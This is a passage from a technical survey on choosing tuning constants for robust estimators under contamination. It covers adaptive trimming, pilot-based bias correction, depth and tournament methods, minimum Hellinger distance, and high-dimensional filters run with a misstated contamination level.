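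Rieder and colleagues also studied the effect of the number of parameters. The direction of the effect is easy to work out for the centre of a normal vector with d independent components of variance 1. The counterpart of the median is the spatial median, the point with the smallest total distance to the observations. Its loss on clean data is d/(E|X|)² − 1, where |X| is the length of a standard normal vector. This is 57% in one dimension, 27% in two, 18% in three and 5% in ten. In high dimensions nearly all clean observations lie at about the same distance from the centre, so pulling them to a common distance discards little information. Even the spatial median, which needs no radius, then loses almost nothing in total squared error. This holds when contamination replaces whole vectors, but an analyst can't rely on it when single bad entries are scattered across many otherwise good vectors.

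### How well the formulas work in small samples

All these losses come from large-sample formulas. Kohl checked them for normal location by calculating exact maximum errors for samples of 16, with clean data and with 5% contamination (r = 0.2). The calculation leaves out samples in which at least half the values are contaminated, because no method can extract anything useful from them. At 5% contamination, about one sample in three million is left out. The last column gives the large-sample formula's prediction.

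| Estimator | Tuned for | Error on clean data | Maximum error at 5% | Large-sample prediction at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | r = 0 | 1.000 | unbounded | unbounded |
| c = 1.492 | r = 0.2 | 1.035 | 1.450 | 1.16 |
| c = 1.356 | r from 0.1 to 0.4 | 1.049 | 1.431 | 1.16 |
| c = 0.824 | r from 0 to 2 | 1.145 | 1.443 | 1.23 |
| c = 0.718 | any r | 1.176 | 1.465 | 1.26 |
| Median | – | 1.446 | 1.713 | 1.63 |

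The large-sample formula greatly underestimates the error. One reason is that the number of bad values varies from sample to sample. It averages 0.8 here, but some samples contain two or three, and the formula doesn't account for the extra scatter this causes.

The formula works much better as a guide to choosing between estimators. Kohl found that the best clipping point for this situation is 1.130, with a maximum error of 1.418. The estimator for a completely unknown radius is only 3.3% worse than this optimum, although the large-sample formula predicts a loss of 8.5%. The estimator tuned for the right radius, with c = 1.492, does slightly worse than two of the estimators tuned for a range of radii. The large-sample formula clips too little in small samples, and allowing for larger radii happens to correct this.

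Ruckdeschel explained the pattern by adding the next term, of order 1/√n, to the large-sample formula. For symmetric models such as the normal, Huber's type of estimator remains optimal, but the best clipping point is somewhat lower. At r = 0.1 and n = 100, it is 1.72 instead of 1.95. The uncorrected clipping point has an exact maximum error only 0.4% above the best at that sample size, but 8.7% above it with five observations. For a completely unknown radius, the refined clipping point varies little with n, and the guaranteed loss is smaller than 18.1% at every sample size. Ruckdeschel recommends a clipping point of about 0.7 in this case.

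### Other criteria and a fixed contamination fraction

Relative loss is a reasonable criterion, but other criteria lead to different estimators. Relative loss treats an 18% increase as equally bad whether the unavoidable error is small or large. If the analyst cares instead about the absolute increase in squared error over the best achievable value, and again can't rule out any radius, the median is the best choice. Its excess is largest on clean data, at 0.57 (in units of 1/n), and shrinks as r grows. For any c above zero, the excess eventually grows without limit, because the line for c rises more steeply than the median's.

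An analyst who can attach probabilities to different radii can do better by minimizing the expected maximum error than by guarding against the worst radius. The maximum error is linear in r², so its expected value depends only on the mean of r², and the best clipping point is the one for the root-mean-square radius. Suppose a sample of 100 is clean with probability 90% and has 10% contamination otherwise. The radius is then 0 or 1, the mean of r² is 0.1, and the best clipping point is about 1.18. Its expected maximum error is about 4% below that of c = 0.718. However, the probabilities have to come from experience with similar data, and if the sample is contaminated, this clipping point does worse than c = 0.718.

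For symmetric contamination, the result also holds when the contamination rate ε stays fixed as n grows. A more common objection is that the theory lets contamination shrink with n, while a real source of data may have the same error rate at every sample size. Huber's worst-case variance at a fixed ε equals the formula in this section with r² = ε/(1−ε), multiplied by 1/(1−ε). That factor is the same for every clipping point, so it cancels in the relative loss, and the same c = 0.718 and 18.1% apply when ε is fixed and completely unknown.

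With one-sided contamination and a fixed ε, r = ε√n increases with the sample size. At 5% contamination, r is 0.2 for 16 observations, 0.5 for 100 and 5 for 10,000. As r grows, the best estimator approaches the median, and the loss from using c = 0.718 approaches its large-r limit. At ε = 0.10, the worst-case bias is 0.152 for c = 0.718 and 0.140 for the median. The difference is 8.7%, or about 18% in squared error, and more data does not remove it. The ratio of the two biases hardly changes even at 40% contamination, although the shrinking theory badly underestimates the biases themselves there. It predicts 0.50 for the median, whose true bias is 0.97.

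Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar kept ε fixed, so their approach can serve as a check at realistic sample sizes. Ruckdeschel converted their contamination fractions into radii and compared the exact maximum errors for samples of 5 to 100 observations. Wherever a comparison was possible, the maximum error of their estimators was within 1% of the error at the best clipping point. The large-sample formula was equally close at n = 100.

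A fixed ε does change how much it helps to know ε. With 10,000 observations and between 1% and 10% contamination, the radius is between 1 and 10. Over that range, a clipping point of 0.22 loses at most 1.5%, and the median, which needs no tuning, loses at most 6%. In samples this large, the choice of clipping point matters mainly when the contamination fraction is well below 1%.

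## Choosing the tuning constant by minimising an estimated error

The radius-minimax estimator relies on the analyst's judgement about ε. An older approach uses the data to choose the tuning constant. The analyst computes the estimate for many tuning constants, estimates the error of each from the same sample, and keeps the one with the smallest estimated error. This works well when contamination is symmetric, because the error then consists only of variance, which can be estimated from the sample. One-sided contamination also causes bias, which the variance does not reflect, so the rule can pick the candidate with the largest true error.

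### Jaeckel's adaptive trimmed mean

Jaeckel (1971), in *Some Flexible Estimates of Location*, developed this approach for the centre of a symmetric distribution. For trimmed means it has four steps:

1. Fix a range of trimming shares α, for instance from 6% to 25% at each end.
2. For each α in the range, compute the trimmed mean M.
3. Estimate its variance. Replace every trimmed value with the nearest value that was kept, average the squared distances of all n values from M, and divide by (1−2α)².
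4. Report the trimmed mean whose estimated variance is smallest.

Statisticians call the replacement in step 3 Winsorising. It is needed because a trimmed observation still affects the estimate. Moving that observation from the far left to the far right would change which other observations are trimmed. Huber (2002) notes in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics* that the Winsorised sample gives the correct standard error for the trimmed mean in large samples.

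In the earlier sample of ten observations with a misplaced decimal point, the estimated variance (in units of 1/n) is 9.4 for the mean, 0.80 with 10% trimmed from each end, 0.78 with 20%, 0.63 with 30% and 0.25 with 40%. Minimising this estimate correctly rules out the mean, but it selects 40% trimming, which keeps only two observations, 0.0 and 0.2, that happen to be close together. Even the best estimator has a variance of 1 on clean normal data, so 0.25 is far too low. The trimming proportion therefore needs an upper limit. With a limit of 25%, the rule selects 20% trimming, and the trimmed mean is 0.1.

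Jaeckel proved that in large samples the chosen estimator is as good as the best member of the family for the distribution at hand. The analyst does not need to know ε or the shape of the contamination, as long as the whole distribution is symmetric.

The result holds even though the rule is bad at finding the best trimming share. *Adaptive Choice of Trimming Proportions* (Jurečková, Koenker and Welsh, 1994) cites a result by Peter Hall that the chosen share differs from the best one by an amount of order n^(−1/4). Leaving constants aside, that is 0.1 for 10,000 observations. The resulting change in the estimate is only of order n^(−3/4), or 0.001, compared with sampling noise of 0.01. Under symmetry, every trimming share estimates the same centre, and the variance usually changes little with the share, so a wrong share does little harm. Jurečková and colleagues attribute the slow convergence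 to kinks in the estimated variance curve. If the weights fall smoothly to zero instead of dropping abruptly at the trimming point, the error in the share improves to order n^(−1/2) and the change in the estimate to order n^(−1).

They also compared Jaeckel's rule with fixed trimming in simulations. The data came from Student t distributions, which are symmetric and have heavier tails the fewer degrees of freedom they have. With one degree of freedom (the Cauchy distribution) the tails are so heavy that no mean exists, and with twelve the distribution is close to normal. These are the mean squared errors for samples of 25:

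| Degrees of freedom | Fixed 10% | Fixed 25% | Jaeckel, 6% to 25% | Jaeckel, 6% to 44% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.419 | 0.139 | 0.156 | 0.119 |
| 3 | 0.071 | 0.065 | 0.066 | 0.071 |
| 12 | 0.042 | 0.045 | 0.044 | 0.050 |

The rule avoids the very poor result of 10% trimming on Cauchy data, but so does always trimming 25%. With 100 observations, the rule has a clearer advantage on nearly normal data, where its error is 8% below that of fixed 25% trimming.

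Minimising an estimated variance does more harm to confidence intervals and tests. The smallest of many noisy variance estimates is usually too small, so an analyst who treats the chosen trimming share as fixed in advance gets intervals that are too short. With 25 nearly normal observations and trimming shares up to 44%, Jurečková and colleagues had to raise the usual critical value by 56% to get a correct 5% test. With shares up to 25%, the necessary increase was 11%.

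Welsh's *The Trimmed Mean in the Linear Model* (1987) extended data-chosen trimming to regression. *Empirical likelihood for generalized smoothly trimmed mean* (2024) still uses Jaeckel's rule in its data examples.

### Hogg's selectors and the Princeton study

Robert Hogg's 1974 review *Adaptive Robust Procedures* described a quicker method. Instead of estimating a variance for every candidate, the analyst computes one measure of how heavy the tails are and uses it to pick from a short list of estimators. Hogg's measure was

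Q = [U(0.05) − L(0.05)] / [U(0.5) − L(0.5)],

where U(0.05) is the average of the highest 5% of the observations, L(0.05) is the average of the lowest 5%, and U(0.5) and L(0.5) are the averages of the upper and lower halves. Q is about 2.6 for normal data and 3.3 for the heavier-tailed double exponential distribution. A low value leads to the mean or to an estimator that gives extreme values even more weight, and a high value leads to heavy trimming. Like Jaeckel's rule, this method assumes that the distribution is symmetric and that only the weight of its tails is unknown.

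The Princeton robustness study of 1970–71 tested adaptive estimators alongside fixed ones. It simulated about 70 estimators under about 20 distributions, mostly with 20 observations per sample (Hampel, *Robust Estimation*, 1973). Huber, who took part, as did Hampel, recalls that John Tukey's main aim was to find compromise estimators that do well everywhere between the normal distribution and very heavy tails. Huber's estimator and the trimmed means did quite well. When distant outliers were possible, the best estimators were M-estimators whose ψ returns smoothly to zero, so they ignore very distant values completely. Hampel describes estimators that try to learn the whole distribution as "more nonparametric than robust in spirit", but reports that a mild form of adaptation was useful.

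The study therefore supports modest adaptation to unknown tails. However, its main measure of performance was variance, which does not measure how well an estimator performs when all the contaminants lie on one side.

### Why one-sided contamination defeats the rule

Suppose 90% of the data come from N(0,1) and the other 10% all equal 2. The true centre is 0. For a sample of size n, the mean has bias 0.10 × 2 = 0.20 and variance (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 − 0.20²)/n = 1.26/n. The median's bias is 0.14, the worst case for ε = 0.10. Its variance is 1/(4f²n), where f = 0.356 is the density of the data at the median, which gives 1.98/n.

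A rule that compares variances picks the mean, because its variance is smaller. But with 1,000 observations, the mean's squared error (squared bias plus variance) is 0.20² + 0.00126 = 0.041, and the median's is 0.14² + 0.00198 = 0.021. The median has the smaller error from about 35 observations upwards, yet more data make the rule more likely to pick the mean.

The same calculation for other trimming shares gives:

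| Trimmed from each end | Variance × n | Bias | Mean squared error at n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (the mean) | 1.26 | 0.200 | 0.041 |
| 6% | 1.44 | 0.214 | 0.047 |
| 10% | 1.64 | 0.204 | 0.043 |
| 25% | 1.58 | 0.154 | 0.025 |
| 50% (the median) | 1.98 | 0.140 | 0.021 |

If Jaeckel's rule may choose between trimming 6% and 25%, it picks 6%, which has the largest error in the table. Light trimming is worse here than no trimming because it removes good observations from the low end while leaving most of the bad ones in place. Huber's estimator with the radius-minimax clipping point of 0.718, which doesn't depend on the data, has a bias of only 0.152.

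Hogg's measure also fails for these data. Q is 2.29, below the normal value of 2.6, because the contaminants widen the upper half of the sample more than they lengthen its tails. The selector would therefore classify the tails as lighter than normal and choose the mean, or something less robust.

The failure doesn't depend on the spike of 100 identical values, which an analyst would notice in a sample of 1,000. If the contaminants come from N(2,1) instead, the rule still picks the mean, which has a variance of 1.36 and a bias of 0.20, over the median, which has a variance of 1.90 and a bias of 0.13.

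Whether the rule chooses wrongly depends on how far out the contaminants are. If they all lie at a distance a, the mean's variance is 0.9 + 0.09a², which exceeds the median's once a is above 3.46. Gross errors such as misplaced decimal points usually lie beyond that, and the rule then correctly chooses the median. But with 1,000 observations, the median is the better choice from a = 1.43 onwards, so the rule chooses wrongly between 1.43 and 3.46. Near the upper end of that range, the mean's squared error is almost six times the median's.

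The bias would be the same in every new sample from the same source, so the variance doesn't measure it. It can't be estimated from the data either, because under Huber's model the data don't determine the true centre.

A poorly chosen trimming share is also no longer harmless when the distribution is asymmetric, because different shares estimate different quantities, as the bias column shows. Jurečková and colleagues prove that random error in the chosen share can move the estimate by an amount of order n^(−1/4), much more than ordinary sampling noise. They conclude that adaptation in the usual sense is impossible for asymmetric distributions.

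Jaeckel was aware that asymmetry matters. A few months before publishing the adaptive rule, Jaeckel (1971), in *Robust Estimates of Location*, analysed the kind of shrinking, asymmetric contamination that Rieder and colleagues later used. But the aim there was to find the estimator with the smallest mean squared error under the worst contamination, which doesn't require estimating the bias from the data.

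### Using a pilot estimate to measure bias

A more recent family of estimators has been the subject of many attempts to choose the tuning constant from the data. Qin and Priebe (2016), in *Robust Hypothesis Testing via Lq-Likelihood*, give each observation a weight equal to its density under the fitted model, raised to the power 1−q. For a normal model with variance 1, the weight falls with the distance d from the estimate in proportion to exp(−(1−q)d²/2). With q = 1 all weights are equal and the estimate is the mean. With q = 0.5, an observation at distance 2 has 37% of the weight of a central one, and an observation at distance 4 has 2%. For a location problem, this is the same as minimising the density power divergence, a measure of the mismatch between data and model whose tuning parameter equals 1−q. (In other problems the two agree after a bias correction.)

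Qin and Priebe choose q the way Jaeckel chose α, by minimising the estimated variance. They tested this on samples of 50 in which the contaminants had the same centre as the rest of the data but a much wider spread. On clean data, their test of the mean was nearly as powerful as the classical one, and at every contamination level it was more powerful than the Wilcoxon and sign tests, which use only the ranks or signs of the observations. At 30% contamination, the chosen q averaged about 0.6. But the contamination was again symmetric, and they call for a more robust way to choose q. They also warn that the estimated variance becomes unreliable in models with many parameters.

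The obvious reply to the one-sided example is to estimate the bias as well. In *Choosing a Robustness Tuning Parameter* (2005), Warwick and Jones do this for the density power divergence with the help of a pilot, a robust estimate P computed in advance. If T is the estimate for a given q and V its estimated variance times n, they minimise

(T − P)² + V/n.

The first term estimates the squared bias. This estimate does not assume symmetry, but it does assume that the pilot estimator has little bias.

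In the example with 10% of the data at 2, the result depends heavily on the pilot. In large samples, the estimate is 0.200 for q = 1, 0.162 for q = 0.5 and 0.098 for q = 0. With 1,000 observations, q = 0 is the best choice, with a mean squared error of 0.012. If the pilot is the estimate for q = 0, the criterion selects an estimate of about 0.104, which is close to the best available. If the pilot is the estimate for q = 0.5, it selects about 0.168, and if the pilot is the mean, it selects the mean. In all three cases, the selected estimate is within 0.01 of the pilot.

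An analyst who already has a nearly unbiased pilot still has a reason to choose a tuning constant, because the pilot is inefficient on clean data, where a good rule should move towards the mean. The criterion moves that way only part of the time, because (T − P)² is positive even when neither estimate is biased. On clean normal data, a direct comparison between the mean and any less efficient pilot favours the mean in about 68% of large samples.

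In *On the "Optimal" Density Power Divergence Tuning Parameter* (2021), Basak, Basu and Jones tried to remove the dependence on the pilot by using the selected estimate as the next pilot and repeating until the selection stops changing. This reduces the influence of the starting point but also removes the allowance for bias. When the procedure stops, the pilot and the selected estimate are the same, so the bias term is zero there and almost zero for neighbouring values of q. If the grid of q values is fine enough, the procedure can therefore stop only at a local minimum of the estimated variance. In the example, the variance falls steadily from 2.45 at q = 0 to 1.26 at q = 1, so the procedure ends at the mean whichever pilot it starts from. Distant outliers are less of a problem because they inflate the variance of the mean, which moves the minimum to a smaller q.

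Selection by agreement between estimates compares many assumed levels with each other and so avoids relying on a single pilot.

### Data-driven cut-offs

Gervini and Yohai's *A Class of Robust and Fully Efficient Regression Estimators* (2002) chooses a rejection point instead of minimising an estimated error. It starts from a very robust fit and divides the residuals by a robust estimate of their spread. Beyond a fixed threshold such as 2.5, it compares the share of large residuals with the share expected under a normal distribution. If the largest excess is 3 percentage points, the method removes the 3% of observations with the largest residuals and fits the rest by least squares. On clean normal data the excess shrinks to zero as the sample grows, so the method removes almost nothing and becomes as efficient as least squares.

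The excess is in effect a lower estimate of the contamination fraction, which is the kind of estimate that data can provide. The method may assume nothing about the symmetry of the contaminants, but it can remove them only if they are far from the median. In the example, the contaminants lie 1.86 from the median, inside the threshold. Only 1.20% of the data are more than 2.5 from the median, slightly fewer than in clean data, so there is no excess to remove, as with the replaced values in Kohl's simulation. The final estimate is close to the mean and nearly as biased.

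### Tuning a regression by its estimated prediction error

In regression, minimising an estimated error can work even when the contamination is one-sided. Bellec and Koriyama (2023), in *Error estimation and adaptive tuning for unregularized robust M-estimator*, study Huber's method for a regression with n observations and p predictors, where p is a sizeable fraction of n. The classical variance formulas fail in this setting. The error of interest is the average squared difference between the fitted and the true regression line at a new observation. They estimate it by

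p × (sum of squared clipped residuals) / (m − p)²,

where m is the number of residuals that the method does not clip. Everything in the formula is observable. Without clipping, m equals n and the formula becomes p/(n−p) times the usual estimate of the noise variance, which is the familiar result for least squares.

The analyst computes this number for each clipping point on a grid and keeps the point that gives the smallest value. Bellec and Koriyama prove that, with a suitably fine grid, the error of the chosen fit approaches the smallest error over the whole range of clipping points. Earlier guarantees for data-driven tuning held only up to a constant factor. In simulations with 4,000 observations, 1,200 predictors and noise of infinite variance, the selected clipping point performed almost as well as the best of 101 candidates.

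The noise may be asymmetric and need not have a mean, but it must be independent of the predictors, which must be clean and normally distributed with mean zero. (The proof also requires the noise to contain a smooth component, which the authors suspect is unnecessary.) These assumptions eliminate the bias that makes Jaeckel's rule fail. If every predictor value changes sign while the noise stays the same, the error in every estimated coefficient also changes sign. The new predictors are exactly as likely as the old ones, so errors in the two directions are equally likely even when the noise is asymmetric, and the error consists entirely of scatter.

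This argument doesn't cover an intercept, and the model of Bellec and Koriyama has none. Contamination in one direction shifts the general level of the responses, so estimating that level brings back the location problem, including its hidden bias. The argument also fails for the slopes if bad responses are more common at high values of a predictor, as when a sensor fails in hot weather. Changing the sign of the predictors would then no longer produce equally likely data, and a clipping point with a small estimated error could still give a badly biased slope.

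## Estimators that need no contamination level

Some estimators achieve the best possible rate without any setting that depends on ε. The median does this for the centre of one-dimensional data, and related methods do it in many dimensions and for general models. Most of these estimators lose accuracy on clean data or take too long to compute in high dimensions.

### Where ε enters the median's error

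Take θ = 0 and put all the contaminants far to the right. The share of the data below a point x to their left is then (1−ε)Φ(x). In an infinite sample the median is the point b where this share reaches one half, so

b = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1−ε))).

This is 0.066 at ε = 0.05 and 0.14 at ε = 0.10. No other Q shifts the median further, because contaminants below the median can only move it left.

A finite sample adds the 95% margin of 1.36/√n for observed shares, which also appeared in the lower bound on ε. Replacing one half with 1/2 + 1.36/√n in the calculation gives

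|median − θ| ≤ Φ⁻¹((1/2 + 1.36/√n)/(1−ε)) ≈ 2.51 · (1.36/√n + ε/2),

where the approximation holds when both terms are small. This is the minimax rate, 1/√n + ε. With 10,000 observations and ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.102. The simpler bound that Luo and Gao quote has ε in place of ε/2 and gives 0.163.

The fraction ε appears only in this error calculation, where it converts a share of all the data into a share of the clean data. Computing the median does not require ε.

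### Tukey's median in many dimensions

When each observation is a vector of p measurements, with independent clean components of variance 1, the analyst could take the median of each coordinate separately, but all p medians shift at once if the contaminants are extreme in every coordinate. At ε = 0.10 each median can be off by 0.14, so with 100 coordinates the estimate can be 1.4 away from the true centre. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (Chen, Gao and Ren, 2015) proves that the worst-case squared error of this estimator is of order p(1/n + ε²), while the best possible order is p/n + ε².

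Tukey's median, the point with the greatest depth, achieves the better rate. The depth of a point is the smallest share of the observations on either side of any flat boundary through it. In one dimension, Tukey's median is the ordinary median.

A short argument explains why the dimension does not multiply ε. Every boundary through the true centre leaves half of the clean data on each side, so the centre has a depth of at least (1−ε)/2. For a point at distance t from the centre, consider the boundary at right angles to the line joining them. Only a share Φ(−t) of the clean data lies beyond it, so the point's depth is at most (1−ε)Φ(−t) + ε, even if all the contaminants are there too. The deepest point must be at least as deep as the centre, which requires

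t ≤ Φ⁻¹(1/2 + ε/(1−ε)).

At ε = 0.10 this limit is 0.28, whether there are two coordinates or two thousand. It becomes infinite at ε = 1/3, the highest breakdown point of Tukey's median. Sampling noise adds an error of order √(p/n). With 10,000 observations of 100 coordinates, and ignoring constants, coordinate-wise medians can tolerate about 100 contaminated observations before their guarantee gets worse than for clean data, compared with about 1,000 for Tukey's median.

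Chen and colleagues estimate a covariance matrix in a similar way. They choose the matrix that, after rescaling by a known constant, splits the squared observations as evenly as possible in every direction. Their estimator also achieves the best rate without using ε.

Depth-based estimators are hard to compute because the depth of a point depends on all directions at once. The computing time grows exponentially with the dimension, and Chen and colleagues consider their depth-based covariance estimators practical only up to about ten dimensions.

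### Pairwise tests for general models

Chen and colleagues' general decision theory extends adaptation to ε beyond centres and covariances. It starts with a choice between two candidate distributions, P₀ and P₁. Let A be the set of values where P₀ has the higher density. The difference P₀(A) − P₁(A) is the total variation distance between the candidates, the largest difference in the probabilities they assign to any event. The test, called the Scheffé estimate, picks the candidate whose probability for A is closer to the share of the data in A.

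If the candidates are N(0,1) and N(1,1), A contains every number below 0.5. N(0,1) gives A a probability of 0.69, and N(1,1) gives it 0.31. The analyst therefore chooses N(0,1) if more than half of the observations are below 0.5.

Contamination changes the expected share in A by at most ε. It therefore can't reverse the decision in a large sample unless ε is at least half the gap. If the total variation distance D is greater than 2ε, the two error probabilities add up to at most

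4 exp(−n(D−2ε)²/2).

In the example, with ε = 0.10 and 500 observations, this is below 0.001. As with the median, the analyst needs ε to compute the bound but not to run the test.

The classical likelihood ratio test multiplies one factor per observation. When it compares N(1,1) with N(0,1), a single value of 1,000 contributes a factor of e^999.5 in favour of N(1,1) and decides the test alone. Huber's optimal robust test clips these factors, but its cut-offs depend on the contamination level ε. The Scheffé estimate uses only whether each observation falls inside or outside A, so it limits the influence of extreme values without needing ε.

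To estimate a distribution, the analyst runs a tournament:

1. Choose a finite list of candidates such that every distribution in the model is within a small distance δ of at least one of them.
2. Test every pair of candidates.
3. Report the candidate that loses the fewest tests.

With high probability, the candidate nearest the truth loses only to close neighbours. A distant candidate loses to all those neighbours and to the nearest candidate, so it has more losses and can't win the tournament. The best δ depends on the sample size and the model's complexity, but not on ε. The resulting error in total variation distance matches the minimax rate. Chen and colleagues apply this method to density estimation, regression with few relevant predictors, and low-rank matrix estimation. In the last two problems, the predictors may be contaminated as well as the responses.

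The tournament is impractical in high dimensions because there are too many candidates. With 20 unknown coefficients and only ten possible values for each, there are 10²⁰ candidates and about 5 × 10³⁹ pairs. A related approach, minimum-distance estimation, chooses the candidate whose probabilities for all the sets A come closest to the observed shares. *Density estimation for Hellinger via minimum-distance estimators* (2026) develops fast minimum-distance algorithms for some structured families, including mixtures of normal densities.

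The theory also requires a measure of error equivalent to total variation distance. In one example, Chen and colleagues estimate a curve and measure error by the largest gap between the estimate and the true curve. They estimate each component of the curve with a median, which doesn't require ε, but they use ε to decide how much fine detail to keep. They left open how to reach the best rate in this problem without knowing ε.

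### The same rate with different constants

Two methods with the same rate can differ greatly in accuracy. The tournament theorem guarantees only a total variation error somewhat above 8ε. At ε = 0.10 this bound is just over 0.8, and the largest possible total variation distance is 1. Two normal distributions with unit variance at a distance of 0.8 have means about 2.6 apart.

The tournament does much better than this when estimating a normal centre. Each test then compares the median with the midpoint between two candidates, so the candidate closest to the median wins. With closely spaced candidates, the tournament's worst-case bias is therefore practically the same as the median's, 0.14. Like the median, it also has a variance 57.1% above the mean's on clean data.

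### Minimum Hellinger distance

Beran (1977), in *Minimum Hellinger Distance Estimates for Parametric Models*, proposed an estimator that avoids this loss on clean data in large samples and also needs no ε. The analyst first estimates the density f of the data without assuming the model, by replacing each observation with a small bump of width h and averaging the bumps. The width h is called the bandwidth. The analyst then chooses the θ whose model density m is closest to f, as measured by the squared Hellinger distance

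∫ (√f(x) − √m(x))² dx.

Basu and Lindsay (1994), in *Minimum Disparity Estimation for Continuous Models*, explain why the Hellinger method can be both efficient and robust. Let δ(x) = f(x)/m(x) − 1 be the excess of data at x relative to the model. Maximum likelihood applied to the smoothed data sets the normal centre θ so that the pulls δ(x)(x−θ)m(x) integrate to zero. The Hellinger method replaces δ with 2(√(1+δ) − 1). This changes little where the model fits well; an excess of 0.1 becomes 0.098. In a large clean sample, δ is close to zero wherever there is much data, so the estimator becomes as efficient as the mean. But where f is 10,000 times m, an excess of 9,999 becomes only 198. As an outlier moves further out, m falls so fast that the outlier's pull shrinks to zero.

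The minimum Hellinger distance estimate discounts contaminants much less when they overlap with the good data. In the earlier example with 10% of the data from N(2,1) and the rest from N(0,1), the estimate from a very large sample with a very small bandwidth is off by about 0.165, compared with 0.13 for the median and 0.20 for the mean.

Basu and Lindsay compared the method with Huber's estimator on 50 simulated samples of 50 observations each. The true centre was 0.

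| Estimator | Standard deviation, clean data | Average estimate, contaminated data |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.144 | 0.306 |
| Hellinger, h = 0.1 | 0.148 | 0.114 |
| Hellinger, h = 0.5 | 0.146 | 0.214 |
| Hellinger, h = 0.9 | 0.145 | 0.262 |
| Huber, k = 0.6 | 0.172 | 0.135 |
| Huber, k = 1.5 | 0.148 | 0.192 |

With bandwidth h = 0.1, the Hellinger estimate had less bias than Huber's estimator with k = 0.6, and its variance on clean data was about a quarter lower. But raising h to 0.9 more than doubled the bias, so an estimator without ε in its formula can still have a tuning constant that controls its robustness.

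The efficiency result requires a smooth model in which different values of θ give different distributions, and it restricts the bandwidth h. *Bayesian Model Robustness via Disparities* (2011) lists conditions under which h must shrink faster than 1/√n but more slowly than 1/n, and drops Beran's requirement that the bumps have a limited width. Basu and Lindsay avoid the bandwidth restriction by smoothing the model with the same bumps as the data. For a normal model with normal bumps, smoothing then loses no information in large samples, whatever the bandwidth.

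The analyst also has to compute the integral numerically and search for the best θ. Density estimates become unreliable in high dimensions unless the sample is very large. Wu and Hooker (2018), in *Asymptotic Properties for Methods Combining Minimum Hellinger Distance Estimates*, replace the bumps with a Bayesian density estimate and keep both efficiency and robustness. Deng and Vidyashankar (2025), in *Private Minimum Hellinger Distance Estimation via Hellinger Distance Differential Privacy*, add random noise during the search to protect the privacy of the people in the data, and still obtain full efficiency in large samples.

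Full efficiency is compatible with the trade-off between clean-data accuracy and robustness that Rieder and colleagues calculated, because the two theories measure different things. *Efficient Robust Estimates in Parametric Models* (Beran, 1981) allows data distributions within a Hellinger distance of order 1/√n from the model. A share ε of distant contaminants produces a squared Hellinger distance of about ε, so ε can be at most of order 1/n. This allows only a handful of distant bad values however large the sample, though a handful is still enough to ruin the mean. In the theory of Rieder and colleagues, a radius of 1 means 100 bad values among 10,000. Beran also measures the error from a target that is approximately the best-fitting parameter for the contaminated distribution, so the error excludes any shift of this target away from θ caused by contaminants that overlap with the good data.

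Another objection is that real data are rounded, and a discrete distribution is at the maximum Hellinger distance from every continuous one. Beran responds by treating the model as discrete too.

### Methods with a misstated level

Many fast algorithms for high-dimensional means do ask for an assumed level. Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, tested what happens when it is wrong. They fixed the true fraction at 0.20 and varied the assumed level from 0.01 to 0.46, using 500 observations in 500 dimensions and averaging five runs. The four data sets were synthetic, with normally distributed clean data:

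- The first had variance 1 in every coordinate and a mixture of subtle and more obvious outliers.
- The second also had variance 1, but an adversary removed the most extreme observations in one direction instead of adding bad ones.
- The third had a standard deviation of 5 in every coordinate and a tight cluster of outliers about as far from the centre as typical good data.
- The fourth had a similar cluster, but the variances fell from 25 in the first coordinate to 0.1 in the last.

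Most methods performed almost identically at every assumed level. The exceptions follow from how each algorithm uses the level:

| Method | Role of the assumed level | Effect of a wrong level |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue filtering | Small allowance when deciding which points to remove | Almost none |
| Quantum entropy scoring | Share of points removed per round | Almost none |
| Quantum entropy scoring with early halting | Share removed per round and limit on the total | Worse if too low |
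| Projected gradient descent | Limit on how much data it can ignore | Worse if too low |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | Share trimmed from each end | Worse on two data sets as the level rose |
| Simplified Lee–Valiant method | Total share removed | Worse on the same two data sets as the level rose |

Eigenvalue filtering and quantum entropy scoring look for directions in which the data vary more than clean data should. They remove suspicious points and repeat until the largest variance falls below a threshold. In the versions tested, the threshold depends on the sample size and the dimension but not on the assumed contamination level. If the assumed level is too low, quantum entropy scoring removes fewer points per round and runs for more rounds. Early halting stops it once it has removed more than twice the assumed fraction of the data, so an assumed level of 1% stops it while most of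 the bad points remain.

Projected gradient descent gives each observation a weight and adjusts the weights to reduce the largest variance in any direction. If the assumed contamination level is β, no weight may exceed 1/((1−2β)n), so at least a fraction 1−2β of the observations must keep some weight. With β = 0.01, the algorithm can give zero weight to at most 2% of the data, even if 20% is contaminated. Its error was nearly constant for β of 0.20 or more.

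The trimmed mean and the Lee–Valiant method remove an amount of data set by the assumed contamination level, whether or not the points look like outliers. At an assumed level of 0.46, the trimmed mean keeps only 8% of the values in each coordinate. On the second and fourth data sets, both methods did worse than the ordinary mean.

The filters that are barely affected by the contamination level rely heavily on knowing the variance of clean data. Their original thresholds did not account for the extra variation that occurs when there are as many dimensions as observations. In a separate test with 500 dimensions and 500 observations, the original versions of the eigenvalue filter and the entropy method had errors of 13.5 and 20.8, compared with 2.5 for the ordinary mean. With the corrected threshold, their errors fell to 1.1 and 1.0.

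In their tests on real data, Anderson and Phillips always gave the algorithms the true contamination level. The data were contaminated word and image embeddings (vectors that a trained model uses to represent words or images). Quantum entropy scoring did best overall, but its good results on language-model embeddings depended on early halting, which does worse when the assumed level is too low. Algorithms like this need a separate rule for choosing the level, such as Lepski-type selection.

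## Lepski-type selection of the contamination level

Lepski-type selection takes an algorithm that needs an assumed contamination level, runs it at several levels and keeps the lowest level whose estimate agrees with the estimates at all higher levels. The resulting error is at most about three times the bound that could be guaranteed if the true level ε were known. The method doesn't require ε, but it does require a bound on the algorithm's error at each level, and it can choose badly if that bound is loose.

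### The selection rule

Robust algorithms that take an assumed contamination level β usually come with a one-sided guarantee. If β is at least the true level ε, the error is at most f(β), where f is a known increasing function. If β is below ε, the error can be arbitrarily large. Choosing a high β to be safe therefore weakens the guarantee.

Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, convert any such algorithm into one that needs no assumed level:

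1. Choose a geometric grid of levels, starting at the highest fraction the algorithm can handle and dividing by the same ratio each time, for instance 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and so on.
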